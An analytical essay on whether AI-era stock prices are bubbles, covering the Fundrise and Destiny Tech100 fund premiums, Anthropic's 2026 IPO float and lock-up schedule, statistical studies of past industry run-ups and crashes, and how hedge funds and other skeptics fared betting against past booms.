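The Fundrise fund, whose holdings included Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, listed on the New York Stock Exchange on March 19, 2026. Within a week, its shares had risen 1,840% to a peak of $575, according to Ji's *The hot Fundrise VCX fund falls 45% as IPO mania subsides*. Its holdings were worth $18.26 a share, so buyers at the peak paid more than $31 for each dollar of assets. The price fell 45% the next day, but the fund still traded at more than 11 times the value of its holdings.

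Valuations of private companies are estimates and can be out of date. But even if Fundrise's holdings had been worth three times the stated figure, buyers at the peak would have paid more than ten times what they were worth. Fundrise's peak price is about as close as AI investments have come to Palm's impossible price.

Arbitrageurs could do little about the mispricing. The ideal trade was to short the fund and buy the private companies it held, but hardly anyone could buy those. Shorting the fund alone was extremely dangerous. Suppose an investor had managed to borrow shares and short them at about $36.50, twice the value of the holdings. The price would then have risen almost 16-fold. At the standard 30% maintenance margin, the investor could have avoided a margin call only by limiting the short to about 5% of their total capital when the position was opened, and would still have been down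 by roughly three quarters of their total capital at the peak.

Destiny Tech100 had an earlier and slower version of the same boom. Ji reports that it reached $105 after its launch in March 2024, when its holdings were worth less than $5 a share. Two years later, it traded at $29.35. Destiny Tech100 (2026) put the value of its holdings at $19.97 a share at the end of 2025, up from $6.44 a year earlier. So the fund's price fell 72% from its peak while the stated value of its holdings more than quadrupled.

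A skeptic who called the fund overpriced in 2024 was therefore right, but the later valuations of the companies it owned give little support to the claim that they were overpriced too. The companies may not have gained quite as much as the fund's figures suggest, because a fund that trades above the value of its holdings can raise its assets per share by selling new shares. If a fund has ten shares and $50 of assets and sells ten more shares at $20 each, it ends up with $250 of assets, or $12.50 a share instead of $5. The prospect of such sales can also justify a modest premium, but not one anywhere near 31-fold.

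By the second half of 2026, it was hard to tell whether Destiny Tech100 was still overpriced. Financial Samurai's *VCX vs DXYZ*, a blog post whose author was buying the Fundrise fund, used Destiny Tech100's last published figures to calculate a 33% premium. But SpaceX had since gone public at a much higher valuation than Destiny Tech100 had been using, and outside estimates put the fund's holdings at $33 to $40 a share, high enough to remove the premium.

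Anthropic's listing on November 19, 2026 let investors buy its shares directly, so they had less reason to pay a premium for a fund that owned some. It also gave the funds a market price for valuing their Anthropic holdings. Destiny Tech100 publishes its valuations quarterly and reported its last year-end value in February. If it keeps to that schedule, its first valuation to reflect Anthropic's market price will come out in early 2027, and premiums calculated before then will rest partly on old estimates.

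### Anthropic's small float

Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, and its underwriters bought another 147 million. The total of 1.127 billion was about 8.4% of the 13.4 billion shares outstanding, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The percentage was nearer 7% if shares that employees and holders of convertible notes may receive later are counted as outstanding. Estimates of 5 to 6% leave out the underwriters' extra shares.

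Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97, valuing the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). By the next day's close, they had fallen to about $88, and buyers at the opening price had lost about a fifth of their money.

Instead of ending the lock-up all at once, Anthropic is releasing shares in stages. MarketWatch gives these maximum figures:

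| Date | Newly saleable shares | Total saleable so far | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | 1,127 million from the offering, 315 million held by staff and others | 1.44 billion | 11% |
| December 15 | 303 million | 1.75 billion | 13% |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million | 2.05 billion | 15% |
| January 19 | 353 million | 2.40 billion | 18% |
| February 2 | 353 million | 2.75 billion | 21% |
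| After the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | About 4.5 billion | 33% |

Short sellers were increasing their positions ahead of the December lockup expiry, according to *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*. Some may have expected the new supply to push the price down, while others may have wanted to protect gains on shares they couldn't yet sell.

A small float makes overpricing possible, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic is overpriced. All 18 parent companies in Lamont and Thaler's study sold less than 20% of their subsidiaries, and half of those subsidiaries clearly never had an impossible price. No other security sets a ceiling on Anthropic's value as 3Com's price did for Palm. Anthropic's share price also rose from $76 to about $120 between November 24 and December 4, before the next shares came out of lock-up, so something besides the size of the float must have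 changed, though the small float may have made the swing larger.

A high borrow fee would suggest that pessimists were struggling to sell short. Lenders and short sellers negotiate these fees privately, but outsiders can estimate them from Anthropic's options. For a share that pays no dividend, a call with a strike price equal to the current share price should cost slightly more than a put with the same terms. Palm's puts cost about twice as much as its calls. A similar gap in Anthropic's option prices would suggest that few shares were available to short. Near-equal prices would mean that skeptics could bet against the company cheaply and that optimists weren't setting the share price alone.

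The December 15 release will be a weaker test, because investors have known the date since the offering and may already have allowed for it. If insiders sell and the price drops, the extra shares could be the cause, as Miller would expect, but so could buyers' suspicion that the insiders know something bad. If insiders sell heavily and the price holds, the small float probably wasn't keeping the price up.

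## Statistical studies of past price run-ups

Most AI companies have no linked security that could expose a wrong price, so skeptics tend to argue that shares that rose this fast have crashed before. But famous crashes are a biased sample, because people write more books about booms that ended badly than about the rest. Several economists have therefore collected every large run-up they could find and tallied what happened next.

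### Fama's challenge

Eugene Fama thinks a bubble is a useful idea only if somebody can predict its end. His Nobel lecture, which *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) quotes, defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline".

A crash alone doesn't meet this definition or prove that the earlier price was irrational. Fama said "In hindsight, every price is wrong" in a 2016 debate with the behavioral economist Richard Thaler, published by Chicago Booth Review.

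Fama also suspects that correct predictions of crashes are luck. In WNIN's *What's a Bubble?* (2013), he complained that after each crash the media find somebody who predicted it and nobody checks that person's other forecasts. The economist Robert Shiller had warned about both dot-com shares and US house prices. Fama said he would be convinced if Shiller predicted the next ten bubbles, and Shiller thought he probably could if he lived long enough. Fama's demand has some justification, because a forecaster who tosses a coin has a one in four chance of being right about two booms, so a few hundred such forecasters will include dozens with that record. The chance of getting ten right is about one in 1,000.

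A deeper problem is that any test of whether prices are wrong requires a model of the right price, which means assuming how much return investors require for bearing risk. Cochrane (2013) quotes Fama's 1970 statement that market efficiency can be tested only within a specific model of this kind. Suppose a researcher assumes that owners of fast-growing companies require 10% a year and finds that they earned 6%. The shares may have been overpriced, or the owners may have been content with 6%. Wang and Chen (2026) similarly argue in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that an AI stock may look expensive because it is mispriced, or because the analyst's model leaves out some of the company's opportunities or misjudges its risk.

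Investors might accept a low return in good times, when they feel safe, but few would knowingly accept a lower return from risky shares than from a government bond. If run-ups predicted returns that low, it would be hard to defend market prices by arguing that the model of expected returns was wrong.

Thaler answered that the only clean tests come from cases such as Palm and 3Com, where one security's price contradicts another's. Fama didn't deny that these mistakes happen, but he called them anecdotes and wanted a method that works systematically.

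### Why a reasonable price can collapse

The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argued in 2006 that uncertainty about a company's growth can itself make the company worth more. A simple formula shows why. If a share will pay a dividend of $1 next year, the dividend will grow at a rate g forever, and investors require 10% a year, the share is worth

1 ÷ (0.10 − g).

With growth of 5%, the share is worth $20. If investors instead think growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the average is still 5%, but the share is worth $12.50 at 2% growth and $50 at 8%, so a fair price today is $31.25. When investors learn which growth rate is correct, the price falls or rises by 60%. A skeptic who predicted the fall would seem insightful half the time, even though the original price was fair.

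No company grows at 8% forever, and in Pástor and Veronesi's model the uncertain growth lasts a limited time, which reduces the effect of uncertainty on prices. They estimated that the uncertainty needed to justify Nasdaq prices at the peak was high but plausible. That uncertainty could also help explain why those shares were so volatile.

Their 2009 paper adds a reason for prices to fall even when the technology succeeds. While a new technology is small, its failure would hurt few people, and investors can spread the risk. Once the whole economy depends on it, they can't, so they require a higher return. If the required return on a share with 5% growth rises from 8% to 10%, its value drops 40%, from $33 to $20, without any bad news about the company. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, summarize the model as predicting that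 technologies with high uncertainty and fast adoption are the most prone to this pattern. AI is highly uncertain and is being adopted fast.

This explanation relies on uncertainty about growth, which nobody can measure directly, so an enthusiast can always assume enough of it to justify the price. But researchers can still test the explanation. If it fully explained past booms, investors could not have predicted the crashes from public information, and in the simple version above, large further gains would have been about as common as large losses.

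### Forty US industries that doubled

To answer Fama's challenge, Greenwood, Shleifer and You sorted US companies into 48 industries and examined monthly returns from January 1926 to March 2014, leaving out industries with fewer than ten firms. They counted a run-up when an industry had returned at least 100% in two years, beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points over the same period, and gained at least 50% over five years. The five-year condition excludes industries merely recovering from a slump. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% within the next two years, measured from any point in that period. A forecaster who called a bubble in 1996 would therefore not be counted as right if the crash came in 2000.

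They found 40 run-ups, of which 21 crashed. An industry picked at random had only a 14% chance of crashing within two years.

| Run-ups | Number | Average return after one year | After two years | Two-year return minus the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 21 | −5% | −42% | −29 points |
| Did not crash | 19 | +21% | +46% | +31 points |
| All | 40 | +7% | 0% | 0 points |

So a skeptic would have been right that a crash was more likely than not, but Fama would also have been right that the price rise did not predict unusually low returns, because the losses in the 21 cases that crashed were almost exactly canceled out by the gains in the other 19. Health care shares, for instance, doubled in the two years to April 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years.

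Fama's position depends on comparing the industries with the market, which also did badly. Over the two years after a run-up, the industries and the market both earned about 10% less than Treasury bills, whereas an average industry normally earns 21% more than bills. It seems no sensible investor would have accepted such a return in advance. But results varied so much from case to case that the 10% shortfall could easily be due to chance.

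Crashes were more common after larger run-ups. The table below includes a second sample of industry sectors outside the US, from 1987 to 2012, where the chance of a crash in any two-year period was 24%.

| Minimum gain over two years | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Later two-year US return minus the market's | Foreign run-ups | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | +3 points | 237 | 36% |
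| 75% | 77 | 36% | +1 | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0 | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14 | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10 | 51 | 67% |

These percentages are imprecise. If the 40 US run-ups had been independent, a crash rate of 53% would be compatible with a true rate of about 37% to 68%. The uncertainty is greater than that because they weren't independent. Cars, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities all crashed in 1929, and five of the 21 crashes came in the years around the dot-com peak. Grouped by date, the 21 crashes come from only about eight market episodes. A single AI boom could similarly be counted as several run-ups, since AI companies are spread across chips, software and hardware.

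### Which run-ups crashed

The industries that crashed differed from those that did not, even before the crash. In the year before Greenwood and colleagues identified the run-up, the crashing industries' volatility rose relative to that of the wider set of industries, while the relative volatility of industries that did not crash slipped. About 34% of companies in the crashing industries had recently sold a substantial number of new shares, compared with 22% in those that did not crash. Shares in their younger companies had risen more than shares in their older ones, and share prices in the market as a whole were higher relative to earnings. The crashing industries' prices had also risen more suddenly, with the second year contributing 123 percentage points of the two-year gain, compared with 91 for the industries that did not crash.

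Neither trading volume nor sales growth, two plausible warning signs, distinguished the industries that later crashed from those that didn't. Trading was equally heavy in both groups. Sales growth was high in both, so a skeptic could not have identified the crashes in advance by looking for companies with weak sales.

Testing eleven features on 40 cases will turn up some that seem to work only by luck. After a correction that allows about one false discovery in ten, six features still predicted crashes in the US and eight did abroad. Under the strictest correction, only the suddenness of the rise still predicted US crashes. Several features also predicted returns over the next two years, but after correction none reliably predicted whether a US industry would do worse than the market.

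Greenwood and colleagues conclude that the evidence meets Fama's standard, since some of the crashes and low returns were predictable. They don't claim this proves that investors were irrational, because investors can reasonably keep raising their estimate of a new industry until they learn something disappointing. Their strongest evidence against the simple version of Pástor and Veronesi's argument is that big gains did not become more common as run-ups grew. Among US industries that had doubled, 18% went on to beat Treasury bills by another 40% in two years, compared with 13% of those that had risen by 150%.

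Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler disagree about this. They extended the US data to 2024 and repeated the test on an older set of industries from 1871 to 1938. In both samples, prices were again roughly flat on average after a run-up, but both another boom and a crash were unusually likely in the year after an industry had doubled in twelve months. Part of the disagreement arises because Greenwood and colleagues compared large run-ups with smaller ones, while Goetzmann and colleagues compared booming industries with all industries. If both outcomes are more likely, a short seller has a better chance of profiting from a crash but also a greater risk that a further rise will end the bet first.

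### Counts for whole markets

A bubble in AI stocks might raise the whole US market, since companies such as Nvidia and Alphabet make up a large share of the index. Whole markets crash much less often after booms than industries do. Goetzmann's *Bubble Investing* (2015) collected yearly returns for 41 countries since 1900, including markets that wars and revolutions had closed.

| | Doubled again within a year | Halved within a year | Had at least doubled again after five years | Had at least halved after five years |
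|---|---|---|---|---|
| After doubling in one year (72 cases) | 8.3% | 4.2% | 26% | 15% |
| After doubling in three years (460 cases) | 3.7% | 4.6% | 22% | 10% |
| Any year | about 2% | about 2% | 26% | 6% |

Goetzmann concludes that a boom raises the probability of a crash only slightly, since it roughly doubles a very low probability. Five years after a boom, a market was about twice as likely to have doubled again as to have halved.

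Goetzmann's 10 or 15% is lower than the 53% for industries partly because the two studies define a crash differently. Suppose a price doubles to 200, rises to 400 and then falls to 230. Greenwood and colleagues would count a crash if the fall came soon enough, because the price dropped more than 40% from its peak. Goetzmann would count a gain, because 230 is more than 200. His definition is closer to what matters for somebody who sold short at 200 and managed to hold on, while theirs is closer to what people mean by a market crash.

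US history alone provides little evidence about what happens after a large run-up. In the monthly record since 1792 that Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler used, only 65 months ended a three-year period in which the market had doubled. Within the next five years, the market doubled again after seven of those months and lost the whole gain after ten. Many of the three-year periods overlap, so these counts may reflect just one or two historical events.

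Shares in the Casa di San Giorgio, a Genoese financial institution that became a bank, doubled around 1602 in what looks on a chart like an obvious bubble. Goetzmann notes that they didn't return to their old price until 1683, so an investor who sold in 1603 would have waited 80 years to be proved right, longer than in any other case in this literature.

### The warning of December 1996

On December 5, 1996, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed asset prices too high. He gave no price or date, but investors took the question as a warning. The speech is a good test case because a boom and a crash clearly followed.

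The S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, closed that day at 744. It reached 1,527 in March 2000 and then crashed. Its lowest close of 2002 was 777, on October 9, which was still 4% higher than on the day of the speech.

An investor who sold the index short at 744 with the minimum deposit would have received a margin call in 1997. To keep the position open until the peak, the investor would have needed total deposits of about 167 for every 100 sold, up from 50 at the start.

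Moving into cash worked out better. Between the speech and the 2002 low, the index returned roughly 13% with dividends reinvested, while Treasury bills earned nearly 30%. A skeptic who sold and waited was ahead in October 2002, after trailing the market for about five years. That was the most favorable date for the skeptic, and the index had risen to 880 by the end of the year.

Fama cites the speech as a bubble call that failed. In the 2016 debate he said the market never went back to that point, which isn't quite right. The index closed at 677 in March 2009, 9% below its level on the day of the speech. But a banking crisis caused that decline, and it had little to do with the share prices of 1996. An owner who had reinvested dividends since the speech would still have had a small profit.

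### Tests for explosive prices

Another group of researchers looks for the shape of a bubble in the price itself. They start from the equation

today's price = δ × yesterday's price + a random change.

If δ is exactly 1, the price moves randomly, and yesterday's price is the best guess for today's. If δ is above 1, the price tends to grow by a percentage of itself, so the gains get bigger as the price rises. Statisticians call such a price explosive. With a δ of 1.01, a share's expected price doubles in about 70 trading days.

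The test estimates δ and checks whether it is further above 1 than chance would normally produce in a randomly wandering price. Researchers repeat the calculation with each new day's data. They date the start of an episode to when the result rises above a threshold, and the end to when it falls back below it.

This calculation doesn't use the company's earnings. If profits double every few months, a reasonable share price can be explosive too. Phillips, Wu and Yu applied the method to the 1990s Nasdaq in 2011 and tried to address this problem by also testing dividends, which they found were not explosive. But few technology companies paid meaningful dividends in the 1990s, so this was a weak check on whether investors had good reason to expect large profits.

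Sarkar and Wells improved the test by allowing a share's volatility to change, which matters for AI stocks. The 2011 version assumes constant volatility, so a few turbulent months can register as an explosive rise. Sarkar and Wells also set separate thresholds for the start and end of an episode, and they count an episode only after the result has stayed above the upper threshold for two months.

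| Share or index | Explosive episode |
|---|---|
| Nasdaq index, 1990s | April 1995 to September 2000 |
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| TSMC (chip manufacturer) | From September 2025, still running in early 2026 |
| Alphabet | From October 2025, still running in early 2026 |
| Micron (memory chips) | From October 2025, still running in early 2026 |
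| Nasdaq index, 2020 to 2026 | None |

Two of the paper's charts give Nvidia a shorter episode, from January to August 2024. The choice of test makes a much larger difference. For 2022 to 2026, the older test flags 11 of the 12 large technology and chip companies that Sarkar and Wells examined, all except Tesla, while their own test flags six. For 2018 to 2020, before the AI boom, the older test flags 10 of 11 and theirs flags only Tesla. The older test is not much use because it finds a bubble in nearly every large technology company in both periods.

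The newer results aren't conclusive either. Sarkar and Wells set the threshold so that a wandering price would cross it about one time in ten, so one false alarm among 12 companies would be unsurprising. They also calculated a 95% range for each company's δ over the whole period since 2022. Most of the ranges included 1, and only Micron's lay entirely above it. The test can also miss explosive periods. In simulated prices that contained one, it detected between 64% and 98% of them, and it did worst when the period came late in the data.

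*Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025), which used data up to January 2025, found speculative episodes during the AI boom in the Nasdaq and in six of the seven largest US technology companies, all but Apple. It used a later version of the older method, which can find several episodes in one series, and adjusted the individual stocks for market and industry movements. Sarkar and Wells, by contrast, found no episode in the Nasdaq and flagged only Nvidia and Alphabet among the same seven companies. Their method allows just one episode per stock, which may explain part of the difference for individual companies, but it can't explain why they found none in the index. Whether the AI boom was explosive across the whole market therefore depends on the statistical method.

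The Nvidia episode began after unexpectedly good earnings in November 2023 and ended soon after the August 2024 results, when analysts stopped raising their forecasts so quickly. Sarkar and Wells treat this match with the news as a sign that the test works. A believer in efficient markets would say that the price should rise rapidly when profits do and slow when profit growth slows.

### Betting against a run-up after finding one

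An explosive episode can start long before the peak. The Nasdaq stood at about 820 at the beginning of April 1995 and passed 5,000 in March 2000. Its lowest close after the crash, one of the largest on record, was 1,114, so somebody who sold short when the episode began would still have had a loss at the bottom.

The end of an episode might seem a better signal, and in that case it was. By September 2000 the Nasdaq had already fallen substantially from its peak, but it went on to lose roughly another 70%. Nvidia's episode also ended in September, in 2024, when the shares cost about $120 at the end of the month. They were at $147 by November of that year. Even on November 10, 2026, in the middle of a steep decline, they stood about 40% above the price at which the signal had appeared. (They fell further later that month.)

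In the 21 US industry run-ups that ended in a crash, prices peaked on average six months after Greenwood and colleagues could first have identified the run-up, and rose another 30% in the meantime. Four industries peaked in the month of detection, while computer hardware rose for another 17 months. In other countries, prices peaked about four months after detection on average and rose another 38% before then. Indian technology shares rose another 436% before their peak.

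Eleven of the 21 industries that crashed rose by more than 15% before they fell, enough to trigger a margin call under today's minimum US rules. At least 16 of the 19 that never crashed also rose by more than 15%. A short seller who bet against all 40 with the minimum deposit would have faced a margin call on at least 27.

An investor who shorted the computer hardware industry when its run-up appeared in March 1999 would have been down 113% at the peak, and would by then have needed total deposits of about 177 for every 100 sold. Two years after the original sale, the industry was 32% below its starting point and the short was in profit. Holding a short for two years in the precious metals boom of 1979 would have lost money, because prices rose 108%, fell by nearly half, and were still 9% above their starting point at the end.

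Put options would have avoided the margin calls. If a skeptic could have bought a put on each of the 40 industries as soon as the run-up appeared, with a strike price equal to the current price, one-year puts would have paid out an average of about 13 per 100 of shares and two-year puts about 23, based on the returns that Greenwood and colleagues list for each case. The puts would have made money on average only if they had sold for less than those amounts. Under the Black–Scholes formula with zero interest rates, that means an implied volatility below about 33% for the one-year puts and 41% for the two-year puts. The two-year puts do better because many of the crashes came in the second year. Investors couldn't buy options on most of these industries, and the result depends heavily on a few episodes such as 1929 and 2000. But it shows that a high crash rate doesn't by itself make puts a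 bargain, since sellers know about it too and can charge more.

Existing owners can use the same evidence with much less risk. Greenwood and colleagues tested rules that sell an industry after a run-up when features such as suddenness or rising volatility also point to a crash. Over one year, it was practically impossible to beat staying invested. Over two years or more, the rules did significantly better, especially when the money went into Treasury bills instead of the rest of the stock market. These results somewhat overstate the strategy's performance, because the researchers wrote the rules already knowing which features had predicted past crashes.

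## Professional investors in past booms

Hedge funds were well placed to bet against the dot-com boom because they can sell short and employ skilled analysts. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) checked whether 53 hedge fund managers did so from 1998 to 2000, using the quarterly reports in which large US investors list their shareholdings. Brunnermeier and Nagel took the managers' names from lists published before 1998, so that later success couldn't influence who was in the sample. Together the managers owned between $31 billion and $50 billion of US shares, about 0.3% of the market.

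Brunnermeier and Nagel defined technology stocks as the 20% of Nasdaq stocks with the highest price-to-sales ratios. These stocks quadrupled in value in about two years, then lost more than half of that gain from March 2000 to the end of the year.

Most of the managers bought technology stocks. When the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, these stocks made up 31% of their shareholdings, compared with 21% of the market. The managers had cut back in early 1999, but then raised the proportion from 16% to 29% in the quarter to September, while technology's share of the market rose from 14% to 17%. Technology stocks almost doubled in price over the next five months.

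The quarterly reports leave out short positions and derivatives, so a manager who owned $1 billion of technology stocks and had shorted $2 billion of others would look like an enthusiast. Brunnermeier and Nagel therefore estimated the funds' net positions from their monthly returns, using

fund return = α + β × market return + γ × (technology return − market return).

A fund with a hidden bet against technology stocks would tend to do badly when they beat the market, which would make γ negative. For funds run by the five largest managers, β was 0.42 and γ was 0.17. The share of technology stocks in a fund's net shareholdings is

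m + (γ ÷ β) × (1 − m),

where m is their share of the whole market. With m at about 14%, the result is 49%.

That figure is probably too high. When Brunnermeier and Nagel applied the method to the reported shareholdings, it gave 37% instead of the true average of 21%, because the managers also owned many moderately expensive Nasdaq stocks that moved with the most expensive ones. But if the funds had held large hidden short positions in technology, the estimate for them should have been well below 37%, and it was higher.

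Only funds that specialized in short selling had a negative γ, and even they didn't single out technology stocks until after July 1999. One database listed just 12 such funds among 746 hedge funds in December 1998.

### Did the managers know?

To find out whether hedge fund managers had recognized that technology stocks were overpriced, Brunnermeier and Nagel studied when the funds sold them. The stocks peaked at different times. Of the roughly 1,000 that peaked in 1999 or 2000, only 285 did so in the first quarter of 2000. On average, hedge funds owned 0.54% of a company's shares one quarter before its price peaked and 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter, and they kept selling as the price fell. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat similar shares by 4.5% over the following quarter, while their other shares did no better than average.

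Abreu and Brunnermeier's model predicts this, since its informed investors own an overpriced share and try to sell before the others. But the evidence covers only 12 quarters, and chance alone would produce a gap of that size more than one time in twenty. A believer in efficient markets could also argue that these managers were good at judging technology companies and sold those whose prospects were worsening, without any opinion about a bubble. As a group, they still had nearly a third of their shareholdings in technology at the peak.

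The study is more damaging to the idea that the boom lasted because short selling was expensive. That expense can explain why a hedge fund doesn't short an internet company's stock, but not why the fund buys it.

### The South Sea boom of 1720

Shares in London's South Sea Company, which had taken over much of the British government's debt, rose from under £130 in January 1720 to more than £900 in the summer and then collapsed. Temin and Voth (2004), in *Riding the South Sea Bubble*, studied the daily trades of Hoare's Bank, a small private bank in London. They argue that the partners knew a bubble was under way, bought the stock anyway and profited. Neither limits on short selling nor impatient clients constrained the bank, so these common obstacles can't explain why it didn't bet against the stock. Temin and Voth suggest that informed investors may trade against a bubble only when some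 event prompts them to act together.

*Banking as an emerging technology* (Temin and Voth, 2006) describes the bank's accounts, which show how much the partners had at stake. On June 24, 1720, South Sea stock made up 14% of the bank's assets, with the shares valued at roughly their cost of £250. At the previous day's market price of £765, the stock would have made up about a third. The partners were personally liable for all the bank's debts. They sold while prices were still high, and in November 1721 they took more than £27,000 of trading profits out of the bank, equal to about two thirds of their capital in it the year before.

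Historians can read these ledgers because Hoare's Bank, unlike most of its competitors, survived. Some of those competitors may have ridden the same boom and sold too late.

Thomas Guy and Isaac Newton were both skeptics who sold their South Sea stock too early in 1720, with very different results. Guy sold at an average of £420, about half the later peak, and used the profits to found the London hospital that bears his name. According to Financial History (2018), he also acted on the same opinion by selling call options, which obliged him to deliver shares at a fixed price, and lost money because they expired about a month before the price collapsed. According to the same source, Newton bought back in mid-June at about double his selling price and kept buying until just before the collapse.

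### Tiger Management

Julian Robertson, the founder of Tiger Management, was the best-known manager to stay out of the dot-com boom. He bought cheap shares and shorted expensive ones. Brunnermeier and Nagel estimate that Tiger's Jaguar fund had a small net short position in technology stocks from January 1999 to March 2000.

Tiger's assets peaked at $21 billion in 1998. In his closing letter to clients, Robertson (2000) wrote that they had withdrawn $7.7 billion since August of that year. About $6 billion remained, so investment losses must account for the other $7 billion or so, roughly as much as the withdrawals. He also reported that Tiger returned 31.7% a year over its first eighteen years, which would multiply a client's money about 140 times, and that the money grew 85-fold over the fund's whole life. A client who stayed to the end therefore lost roughly 40% after the peak.

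Tiger's troubles had causes besides its refusal to buy technology stocks. The firm lost $2 billion on the Japanese yen in 1998, according to *Tiger Management closes* (Karchmer, 2000). Burton, Parmar and Henry (2022) say in an obituary of Robertson that this was the loss that drove clients away. Tiger's largest holding, US Airways, fell 37% in 1999. Some of that fall may reflect investors abandoning old-economy shares, but an investor could have avoided internet stocks without putting so much into an airline.

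In October 1999, Robertson tried to slow the withdrawals by extending the notice period from three months to six. Jaguar still lost about a quarter of its assets to withdrawals in the last three months of the year, and its investments lost another 13.8% in January and February.

On March 30, 2000, twenty days after the Nasdaq's peak, Julian Robertson announced that Tiger Management would close. In his letter, he called the technology craze a pyramid destined for collapse, but wrote of the timing, "in this regard I have no advantage." Technology stocks did collapse, but by then Tiger had sold most of its portfolio.

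Tiger's closure resembles Shleifer and Vishny's model of client withdrawals, but its losses on the yen and the airline make it a less clear example. Clients who left after several unrelated losses may have simply concluded that the manager was no longer a good investor.

### Soros and Druckenmiller

Stanley Druckenmiller ran Quantum, the main fund of Soros Fund Management, which was about the same size as Tiger in mid-1998. He also thought internet stocks were too expensive, and he shorted them in early 1999. In a 2015 talk quoted in *Stanley Druckenmiller* (Hopkins, 2018), he recalled shorting $200 million of them in about February and losing $600 million by mid-March, a year before the Nasdaq peaked. A fixed position would lose that much only if prices quadrupled in about six weeks, so he had probably added to it or misremembered one of the figures.

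Druckenmiller then did the opposite and bought technology stocks. Brunnermeier and Nagel found that they rose from less than 20% of the Soros firm's shareholdings to about 60% in the third quarter of 1999. The Los Angeles Times' *Tale of 2 Investors Reflects Split in Market* reported that Quantum was down 5% after the first ten months of the year. It finished the year up 35%, so it gained more than 40% in November and December.

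People at the firm expected a crash the whole time. A Wall Street Journal article from May 2000, reprinted in Technically Speaking's *George Soros : Maybe I don't understand the market* (2011), describes months of Monday meetings about how to prepare for one. The firm was still heavily invested in technology stocks when prices fell in mid-March, and in five days Quantum went from a 2% gain for the year to an 11% loss.

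Druckenmiller says he sold all his technology stocks in January 2000, then watched two junior managers make 3% a day. In March he bought $6 billion of technology stocks within about an hour of the top, and he says he lost $3 billion in six weeks. News reports at the time mostly say he had held his stocks too long, but *Druckenmiller Will Retire As Soros Shakes Up Firm* (Brown and Beckett, 2000) gives one example that fits his version. He sold the last of his shares in Celera Genomics at $250, bought back in at $150 and watched them lose half their value. The $3 billion may be too high for the Quantum fund alone, since it had $9.9 billion in late December and had lost about 22%, or about $2.2 billion, by the end of April.

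Withdrawals didn't force Druckenmiller out of Quantum. Clients had been adding money to the fund in late 1999, and when he left in April 2000, Soros (2000) told shareholders it had raised enough cash to repay everyone who wanted to leave. Druckenmiller abandoned a correct forecast twice, once because it was losing money and once because other people were making money without him. In 2026 he described a milder version of this with Nvidia. *Stan Druckenmiller Says He 'Screwed It Up' With His Nvidia Holdings* (Mishra, 2026) reports that he sold at $800 in February 2024, partly because the market reminded him of 1999, and then saw the price reach $1,200.

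Even so, Quantum's clients did much better than Tiger's. An investor who put $100 into Quantum at the start of 1999 had about $105 at the end of April 2000, after the losses. The same investment in Tiger had fallen to about $67 by the end of February 2000.

### GMO's lost clients

The Boston investment firm GMO also left the boom too early, but it was still in business when the crash came. Its co-founder Jeremy Grantham described this in his January 2021 letter, *Waiting for the Last Dance*. In late 1997, the S&P 500 passed its 1929 record of 21 times earnings, and GMO sold US shares wherever its clients gave it discretion. The market then rose to 35 times earnings. GMO lost half of its asset allocation business, which decided how to divide clients' money among shares, bonds and other assets. Grantham says the crash more than made up for the investment losses.

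GMO had a similar experience earlier in Japan. It had sold all its Japanese shares by 1987, when the market traded at about 40 times earnings, and it trailed other investors for three years as the market rose to 65 times earnings.

How GMO bet probably mattered as much as its patience. It avoided expensive shares instead of shorting them, so it faced no margin calls. When a client left, GMO lost its fees but could leave other clients' portfolios unchanged. A hedge fund that invests borrowed money has less freedom, because withdrawals reduce the capital that supports all its investors' positions.

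The wait was still very long. The S&P 500 stood at about 950 in November 1997 and, after early 1998, didn't close below that level again until July 2002. Pension funds and endowments that fired GMO in 1999 had seen two years of poor results and couldn't have known that the poor results were nearly over.

### Scion Capital's mortgage trade

Michael Burry, who later bought the puts on Palantir, ran the hedge fund Scion Capital. According to Michael Lewis's *The Big Short* (2010), Scion bought its first credit default swaps on subprime mortgage bonds in May 2005. Burry's forecast was about particular loans, many of which charged a low fixed rate for two years and a much higher one afterwards. Such loans made in 2005 would become more expensive in 2007. This could cause defaults even if house prices only stopped rising, because many borrowers would then be unable to refinance.

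Scion lost 18.4% in 2006, while the S&P 500 gained more than 10%. Clients who had hired Burry to pick stocks wanted their money back. He moved the mortgage bets into a side pocket, a part of the fund that clients can't withdraw from, and some clients threatened to sue.

In 2007, Scion made about $750 million for its clients. Lewis puts the portfolio behind the mortgage trade at less than $550 million. An investor who joined when the fund opened in November 2000 had gained 489% after fees by mid-2008, compared with about 2% for the S&P 500. Clients kept withdrawing money anyway, and Burry closed the fund that year.

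The side pocket looks wise in hindsight, but in 2006 Scion's clients couldn't tell whether Burry was early or wrong. If the housing market had held up for several more years, the side pocket would have locked them into a fund that paid premiums every month and got nothing back.

### Melvin Capital and GameStop

Melvin Capital's bet against GameStop, a chain of video game shops, succeeded for years. Melvin's founder, Gabe Plotkin, told Congress in February 2021 that the fund had been short since it opened in 2014 because customers were switching to downloads. GameStop's shares traded above $30 at the end of 2014 and below $5 for much of the spring and summer of 2020.

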